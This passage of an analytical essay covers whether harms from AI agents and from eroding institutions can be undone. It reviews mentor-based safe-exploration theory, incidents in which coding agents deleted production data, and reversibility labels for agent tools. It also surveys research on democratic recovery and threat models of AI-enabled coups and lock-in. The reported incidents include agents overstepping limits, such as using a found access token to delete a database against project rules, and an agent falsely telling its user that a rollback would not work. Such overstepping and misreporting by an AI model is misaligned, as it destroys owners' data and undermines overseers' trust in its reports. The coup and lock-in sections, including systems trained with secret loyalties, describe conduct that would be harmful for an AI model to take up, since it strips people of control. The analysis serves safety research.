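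Whether such an agent avoids traps depends on the probabilities it starts with. In Heaven or Hell, if it starts with equal probabilities, it can only guess. Kosoy concludes that the problem can't be solved without prior knowledge, but considers this a modest requirement for any task that people already do, because those people have the knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the agent. Designers can write it down as a formal specification or have the agent learn it from a person while it works. Much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which favours learning from a person.

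In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that plans cautiously under uncertainty and sometimes defers to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing system that the designers trust. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. It may also do so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward.

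Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. By raising β, designers can make the agent as unlikely as they wish to be the first to cause any given event of this kind within a broad class. This works because one possible model of the world matches the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the altered model in its set, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

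Designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, which makes this unusually strong protection against unforeseen harm. The caution it requires can be extreme, though. The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the altered model's probability as a fraction of that. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help, because the evidence from it should raise the true model's probability before the agent starts acting alone.

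The theorem also covers good events, so an agent cautious enough to avoid causing an unprecedented disaster may also avoid producing an unprecedented cure. It can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. In one example from Cohen and Hutter, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it asks for help less and less often. The main obstacle is computation, since the exact method is feasible only with a very simple set of models.

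### Asking a mentor

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that knows its mentor never enters traps can choose safely after a single demonstration by copying the mentor's action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to its mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple test world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

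Kosoy proved a regret bound for a related arrangement in which the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates the decision to the advisor. If the agent's planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. These results require finite numbers of states and actions, and the list must include the true hypothesis.

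Further work relaxed those requirements. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) gave each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplied these to get the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Small risks compound over many steps, so a low average risk is not enough. They showed that even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty, an agent that asks for help on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero is in general nearly guaranteed to cause one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the added risk relative to the mentor and the rate of asking can both approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

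The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its main theorem covers an agent that has no resets and starts with no knowledge of how its world behaves, even if that world has infinitely many states. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's average regret relative to its mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Regret here compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. An agent in Hell whose mentor would have reached Heaven therefore has almost the largest regret possible, whereas it would count as a success under asymptotic optimality.

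The agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If the match is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. This works only if what the mentor did in one situation works almost as well in a similar one, with any shortfall at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*.

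For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that records only size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this description, only a way to recognize unfamiliar situations. But an agent that has seen only 3 mm spots would then have to recognize a 3.1 mm spot as unfamiliar, which is hard if nobody knows about the jump, and the same difficulty arises at any tipping point.

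The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations get more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table shows what this means for average regret, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed for an average of 0.1 |
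|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a figure of 0.53 means that the guarantee still allows the agent to lose about half of the maximum possible reward over a million steps. The bound on questions grows at the same rate, so the agent might also ask for help on about half of its steps. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent could do much better.

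The bound is so weak because covering a space with many dimensions takes many examples, not because of traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for worlds in which every error is recoverable. Starting the agent with a large set of recorded human decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking. The algorithm would still need to measure similarity perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem in machine learning. It would also still need a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks.

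### Whether a mentor helps with harms nobody foresaw

The correction loop was supposed to deal with harms that nobody had anticipated. A mentor can help with these even if she doesn't know which steps are fatal, as long as she avoids them. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions as they come up, if she can recognize them, because this interferes least with a competent agent. They doubt that she always can, but some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, even though she couldn't explain what was wrong with them.

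A mentor can protect an agent from some harms she hasn't foreseen, as long as her own habits already avoid them. For example, an experienced buyer at a manufacturer may never have sent suppliers ten thousand contradictory orders in one minute, and may have no idea what would happen if someone did. An agent that asks her before doing anything unfamiliar would still be unlikely to send those orders and cause whatever damage might follow.

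A mentor's habits don't protect the agent when those habits cause the harm. Kosoy's guarantee requires an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret against its mentor's performance, so an agent that follows a bad mentor into a trap can have zero regret. An agent that learned from car makers in 1908 would have built cars as they did, and asking them questions would not have revealed the air pollution that nobody foresaw. The test users who seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update might well have said yes if the model had asked whether to flatter them.

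Experience can also be too narrow to cover the scale on which an AI system acts. A career adviser may have encouraged a few dozen people to leave their jobs and seen how most of them fared. If an assistant gives the same encouragement to a million people in a week, it may change the labour market that the advice depended on. An assistant that was good at detecting unfamiliar situations would ask the adviser what to do, but she has never been in that situation either, so her answer would be a guess. The assistant cannot tell this guess from her tested knowledge, since its algorithm just does what she does.

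Mentors are most useful in established work such as surgery and flying, where people know many of the fatal mistakes because others have made them. Pilots, for example, follow procedures that investigators wrote after earlier crashes. That knowledge also came from trial and error, and as Bostrom argued, nobody can learn that way about a loss that leaves no survivors.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might also learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, much as someone may handle food more carefully after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet include this. Such learning would resemble a correction loop, and it could work for traps that have milder versions nearby. It would not help in Heaven or Hell, where the agent cannot recover from its first mistake.

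## Whether the actions of deployed AI agents can be undone

An AI agent's first mistake should be easiest to recover from in software, because a database, unlike a reef, can be copied exactly and restored. An agent that works only on files and databases should therefore do permanent damage only if nobody kept a copy. Since 2025, however, several people and companies have reported that agents deleted valuable data. Some owners lost data despite having backups, and one recovered data that its agent had said was gone.

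### What agents deleted and what people recovered

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025). He tried one anyway and wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of whether people can undo what it did.

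In the best-documented case, an AI agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the backups stored with it.

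Accounts of the recovery conflict mainly because they date from different times. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, so PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were handing over cars without records of who had booked them. The next day he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". Crane has confirmed the recovery, but the explicit claim that it was complete comes from Railway.

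In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not customers set up their own. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume by hand with the same command, as described in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and the public thread ends without a recovery. If Railway already kept disaster backups for everyone, a copy may have existed in that case too. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped him reach someone able and willing to look for a backup. A loss can be irreversible in practice only because the person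 who answers the customer's request doesn't know of a remedy.

Luck also played a part in the recovery of more than 15,000 family photographs that an agent had deleted from a venture capitalist's computer. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, bypassed the Trash folder and that ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped him restore the pictures through a feature of its online storage service.

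The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that relies on the project director's account, describes how an AI agent deleted files at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, in July 2026. The director had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear a cache. An error in the agent's command made it delete everything it could reach, including files on the computer's main drives. The agent tried to stop the deletion, but a safety filter twice blocked the attempt as interference with a running task. After four minutes the director shut the system down himself.

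The post's headline refers to five years of data, but according to the text, about 15 per cent of the archive was lost, including the only known photographs of some heritage sites. Recovery software could list the missing files' names but found only zeros in place of their contents, because the drive had already erased the space to make room for new data. Volunteers can rephotograph any stones that still stand, but the society started recording them because urban growth threatens them.

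Two reports from the autumn of 2026 rest on weaker evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. Sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could make the season again with months of work.

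These cases show how little time a supervisor may have to intervene. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human has to check more often when the system changes the world faster. Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, so any safeguard against the damage has to be in place beforehand. The cases don't show how often agents destroy data permanently, because people publicize dramatic losses and have little reason to announce a routine restore.

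### Why restoring a copy can fail

A backup protects data only from accidents that don't also destroy the backup. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost in a year. The chance of losing two copies is 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but it rises to roughly 1 in 100 if a single command can delete both, so the second copy adds almost no protection. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complains that the warning was buried. Claude Code deleted another organization's database and its snapshots together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026).

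A safeguard may also cover only one way of destroying data. After the PocketOS recovery, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the customer's database had wiped the tables, though the customer did not say that an AI agent had issued it. The reply marked as the solution explained that the storage volume was still intact. To Railway's systems, the command was a valid database instruction, so the safeguards that had rescued PocketOS didn't apply.

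Restoring a backup can also do damage, because it erases whatever people did after the backup was made. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback reverses the user's own edits and database changes along with the agent's. While PocketOS was running on its old backup, its newest customers had no accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still charging them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested whether an agent's edits to text files could be undone. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then used one of three methods to try to remove the agent's edit. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

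| What the colleague did | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

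When the file stays as it is, somebody has to resolve the conflict by hand. The same loss can go unnoticed in a database. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have reported complete success even though the other person's row was gone. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the project's main line and left the agent's in place.

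A backup can't undo a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person responsible for the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose a clinic's agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address. The clinic still has its records and may persuade the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient now knows the diagnosis. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't make readers forget the training method that its long-running model had posted.

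People can make some disclosures harmless afterwards. If an agent leaks a password, the account's owner can change it, and the leaked one becomes useless. This works because a password is arbitrary, so a new one serves just as well. If a clinic's agent leaks a diagnosis, the patient can't change it. The clinic can only apologize or pay compensation, and neither makes the diagnosis private again.

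### Checking whether an action has an undo

One technical response is to sort an agent's actions by how well people can undo them. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) start from a milder problem than deletion, in which a user changes her mind while an agent is halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. *Irreversible* actions, such as deleting the only copy of something, have no practical remedy.

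Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken, the agent cannot comply fully, however well it plans. Their proof follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so its practical value depends on whether someone has classified the actions correctly.

They also define a task's *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They state that an agent should be expected to take at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable negative effects in n steps. If eight of ten tools are idempotent or reversible, that would mean at least four such actions in twenty steps. But this holds only if the other two tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its available tools. An agent that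 reads nineteen files and sends one email takes only one such action.

When a user revises a request, one algorithm looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the revision and cannot be exactly undone. It rewinds the plan to just before that action, reverses or compensates for what came after that point, and plans again from there. An experiment compared the algorithm with starting over and three other approaches in 1,008 runs, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 on tasks such as arranging travel. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5.

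The algorithm averaged 3.07 and starting over averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting over discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for the algorithm. But the algorithm processed about 17 per cent more text, so it did not save computation. The tools were simulated, and Zhai and colleagues designed each revision to contradict an action the agent could compensate for. The experiments therefore show how to waste less work after a recoverable mistake, but provide little evidence about what to do after an irreversible one.

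Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to stop the irreversible action before it happens. Their system relies on rules that a person has written about which tools undo which others. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the full weight w that the rule's author gave it. A step that only compensates scores

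w × (1 − loss)

An action that uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent books a flight that it could cancel for a fee. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the booking scores 0.81 and just passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

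Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. At the retailer, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, even though customers had asked for them. One of the stronger models' scores fell there from 0.455 to 0.213.

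The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a further test, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline had no such rules, so the system refused nearly every change, but the gain was 0.087, against 0.080 with the full set. A weak model that often makes the wrong change will score better if something stops it from making any. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal, and that a task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

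### Labelling tools by reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a set of labels that operators of any agent could use. They applied the labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Class | What recovery would take | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | 333 (62.1%) | Act freely |
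| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state, if no outsider saw the change | 31 (5.8%) | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known remedy at a limited cost | 18 (3.4%) | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 (7.3%) | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | 115 (21.5%) | Never act alone |

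Most of the tools are read-only. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are labeled irreversible. This count is less alarming than a measured one would be, because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance, and they describe the broadest effect a tool could have, not what usually happens when an agent uses it.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, or 50.7 per cent. This review is weaker than an independent check because he is a co-author of the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Even so, he put 67 tools in a more serious class than the draft did and only six in a milder one. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, but he gave that label to only two tools. Either the draft labels overstate how easily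 actions can be undone or the definitions are too vague, for instance about whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure.

Some tools may never fit a single label, such as "restorable" or "not restorable". Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Plain text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor came back in none of the three browsers. Whether an agent could undo closing a tab therefore depended on the browser and the kind of text box it was using.

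To test the labels in practice, the researchers replayed recordings of 2,158 agent runs and noted where a system based on the labels would have stopped to ask for approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to follow. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The label-based system would have caught all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18.

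The extra 11 cases came from treating web requests as possible disclosures once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Visiting a web page can disclose private information, even though it looks like reading, because the address an agent requests can carry that information to whoever runs the site. Without this rule, the system's coverage fell back to 18. This is a useful result about disclosure, but it comes from a small, selected set of attacks on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A request for approval also prevents harm only if someone refuses it.

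Waghmare and Sufi also hoped better labels would let agents interrupt people less often, but in 1,209 harmless runs, requests for approval rose slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. Saving a copy of each file before the agent changed it would have removed only one of those requests, because few of the actions were edits to private files.

### Which losses the safeguards remove

Snapshots, delayed deletion and approval steps deal with different losses. Snapshots, which are copies taken at regular intervals, remove most of the danger from accidental deletion if the agent can't reach them and somebody has tested that they work. The company still loses any work done since the last snapshot, which averages half an hour's worth if it takes one every hour. PocketOS was missing three months of work while it had to rely on its old backup. After its loss, the Mythic Society spent 1.5 million rupees (about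 $18,000) on better storage and off-site copies, a modest price for protecting an archive that nobody can replace.

Delayed deletion protects data written since the last snapshot. Railway already held volumes for 48 hours when customers deleted them through its website, and after the PocketOS incident it extended the delay to commands sent by software and to backups. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of change, which makes mistakes easier to reverse without requiring better judgement from the agent. But someone has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday. If an agent deletes a company's data just after the office closes on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The delay also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites with errors instead of deleting.

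Both measures make disclosure slightly more likely, because each extra copy can also leak. A hospital that keeps ten snapshots of its patient records is well protected against careless deletion, but it has ten more sets of records to guard.

Approval steps are the only one of the three that can prevent a disclosure, since they act before anything leaves the system. They work badly when they exist only as written instructions to the agent. Under Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions, the agent was not supposed to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it ran one anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the service that carries out a deletion to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself. Even then, a person has to read the request properly. At the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, someone supervising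 a hundred harmless tasks a day would get about 157 requests, and after a few weeks of approving them all might well approve a harmful one. The Mythic Society case adds the design requirement that stopping an agent should never need approval.

Limiting what the agent can reach avoids some of this burden. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower access tokens, but they agree that the token the agent found allowed far more than the job it was created for. With a token that could only manage web addresses, the agent's mistaken command would have failed, and nobody would have needed to approve or restore anything. Limiting access also protects private information, which can't be recovered once it has been disclosed. A clinic's scheduling agent needs to know when a patient is free, but it doesn't need the medical notes, and it can't send them to anyone if it can't open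 them.

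## Whether eroded institutions and entrenched power can be reversed

A clinic that gives its scheduling agent narrow access may still lose data, but it keeps its authority over the agent and can change that access later. Political losses can take such authority away. When a ruling party fills the courts and the election commission with loyalists, citizens lose the impartial judges and fair elections they would have used to remove the party. The equivalent in the correction loop is losing the person who revises the objective.

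The best evidence on whether people recover from such losses comes from governments, which have captured institutions many times without any help from AI.

### How often declining democracies recover

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg scores nearly every country's elections and political freedoms each year on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to find countries that became less democratic and then recovered. A decline begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's end, the two together make a *U-turn*, the term used in the version of the study published in 2025.

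Their opening example is Zambia, where the government began restricting assembly and speech after 2011. It seemed secure by 2021, but the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency that year.

| Period | Finished declines | Reversed in a U-turn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1994 | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| Mid-1990s to 2022 | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% |

In 93 per cent of the reversals, the country's score returned to roughly its old level or higher. In the published version, the overall share is 52 per cent and the share for the last thirty years is 73 per cent, as Jezebel's *Study* reported.

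The recent figure probably overstates how often countries recover, because it leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. If none of those ended in a U-turn, the share since the mid-1990s would drop to about 37 per cent.

The method also excludes slow recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976, and its fall doesn't count as a U-turn because six years separated the end of the decline from the start of the recovery. Chile became a democracy again in 1990, seventeen years after Augusto Pinochet's coup, which is also too late to count. Both countries eventually regained the power to choose their governments, but the deaths of the thousands of people whom the two regimes killed could not be reversed.

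Democracies that start to decline usually break down. V-Dem reported in January 2025 that, of the 49 declines since 1994 that began in a democracy and had a known outcome, 41 ended in breakdown. Democracy returned through a U-turn in 54 per cent of those breakdowns.

### Whether the recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from V-Dem's data. They looked only at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether each then kept its recovered score for five years, allowing for a drop of up to 0.05. Before 1994, about four in five did. Since then, by their count, nearly 90 per cent have failed. The two countries that passed in this later period were Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

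The sample contains only 21 recoveries, and five of them ended in 2022, the last year of the data, too late to be judged. Any that ended between 2018 and 2021 had time to fail the test but not to pass it, so the true failure rate may be lower.

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they address different questions. Nord and colleagues examine whether a country returned to its earlier level of democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues examine whether it stayed there. Nord and colleagues also include countries that were never democratic. Of the 68 cases in which a country returned to about its old score, 36 began and ended as non-democracies.

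The thresholds differ as well. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.66 and then slips to 0.60. Nord and colleagues would record a U-turn and no new decline, because the slip is smaller than 0.10. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failed recovery, even though the country is still above 0.50, their threshold for democracy.

Events in Zambia support both studies. Hichilema's government decriminalized criticism of the president, but it later stopped opposition parties from organizing and introduced a cybercrime law that led the US embassy to warn Americans in the country.

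So recovery is common, but lasting recovery is much rarer. Even a short recovery helps the correction loop, because it gives voters another chance to choose. Bianchi and colleagues warn that each authoritarian episode may make the next recovery less likely, but they don't measure this. In March 2026 V-Dem still counted Brazil and Poland, two of the countries whose recoveries they doubt, among 18 that were becoming more democratic. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, point out that the vast majority of democracies founded between 1975 and 2000 have lasted, partly because authoritarian rule is hard to consolidate. But countries where democracy has already broken down once are probably more fragile than most.

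Poland shows why winning an election may not give a new government the authority to undo what the last one did. The Law and Justice party, which took power in 2015, refused to recognize judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal and installed loyalists instead. It also took control of public broadcasting. After Donald Tusk became prime minister in 2023, the Tribunal obstructed his efforts to free the media from party control, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, tried to block bills to reform the Tribunal. Following the rules gave the loyalists time to resist, but breaking them would weaken the respect for law that Tusk was trying to restore. This resembles hysteresis, because the damage remained after voters had removed its cause.

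New leaders may also prefer to keep the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Three years later he replaced his prime minister with the president he had defeated. The move failed, but Bianchi and colleagues think it helped the former president's brother win the next election. They also blame a harsher international climate, in which democratic governments spend less on supporting democracy abroad and authoritarian governments offer their own aid.

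### Mistrust that outlasts its cause

A parliament can replace a judge, but it can't order people to trust the new one, and mistrust can last for generations. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) combined a survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. More than a century after the trade ended, people whose ancestors had suffered the heaviest raids trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that mistrust became a useful habit where people might be kidnapped or sold by those they knew, and that parents passed it on.

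Groups that were already mistrustful might have sold more captives, which would reverse cause and effect. To test this, the two economists used each group's distance from the coast, which affected its exposure to the trade, and again found that exposure lowered trust. They also found that living near the coast was not associated with lower trust outside Africa. By comparing people's ancestry with where they now live, they concluded that most of the effect comes from beliefs and norms that people carry with them, and less from the quality of local institutions.

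This is some of the best evidence that a social loss can outlast its cause by generations, but it is evidence about averages. Morgan Kelly argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many studies of this type overstate their certainty because neighbouring places tend to resemble one another. The result also does not prove that mistrust is irreversible, since no government has made a sustained effort to reverse this loss and then measured the outcome.

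### How AI could make power last

Every ruler so far has depended on officials and soldiers with aims of their own, and every ruler has died. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove both limits on a ruler's power. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and they think people could use it to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

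Such an institution would begin by storing its values. Later readers of a written constitution have to argue about what it means, but a stored AI mind could give its own judgement on cases its makers never imagined. Error correction would keep the stored mind exact, and duplicates in many places would protect it from local accidents.

The institution would also have to act on those values. It could replace its human staff with AI systems that have no goals except its own, after testing them in simulated crises and perhaps reading their thoughts. Nobody would then be able to defect, and no successor would have different ideas.

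Working AI systems have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask it what to do. It could also let many systems vote. If each of five systems had an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be less than 1 per cent. Voting gives no protection if the same experience shifts all five in the same direction, so a cautious institution could also keep its systems away from whatever causes such a shift, at the extreme by stopping all research in philosophy.

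The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines a dominant power that has an AI system enforce a constitution. Its military and police robots obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that don't. Periodically, it reloads the original system to check that later versions haven't strayed. He compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton on call to interpret the US Constitution.

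Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future is locked in when the range of plausible outcomes for it shrinks sharply. This covers cases where nobody can change the outcome and cases where those in power could but won't. The second kind is just as irreversible in practice for everyone without power.

A small group would first have to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI would make this easier because plotters would no longer need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of AI systems loyal to one leader might not refuse such an order. Someone inside an AI company could also train systems to serve them secretly, and those systems could pass on that loyalty as they helped to build their successors. Or a few people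 might get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

The new rulers could keep power indefinitely by securing it for one period at a time. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure another forty. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". As with successive generations of AI, the outcome depends on whether the risk keeps shrinking. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent but each period's preparations halve it for the next, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

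### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose authority without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies lose less by ignoring people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to fear a strike. Handing a task to AI may be a sensible choice for each employer or ministry, and one that refuses may fall behind its competitors.

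The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. People would still hold elections, but the results might have little effect on what happens.

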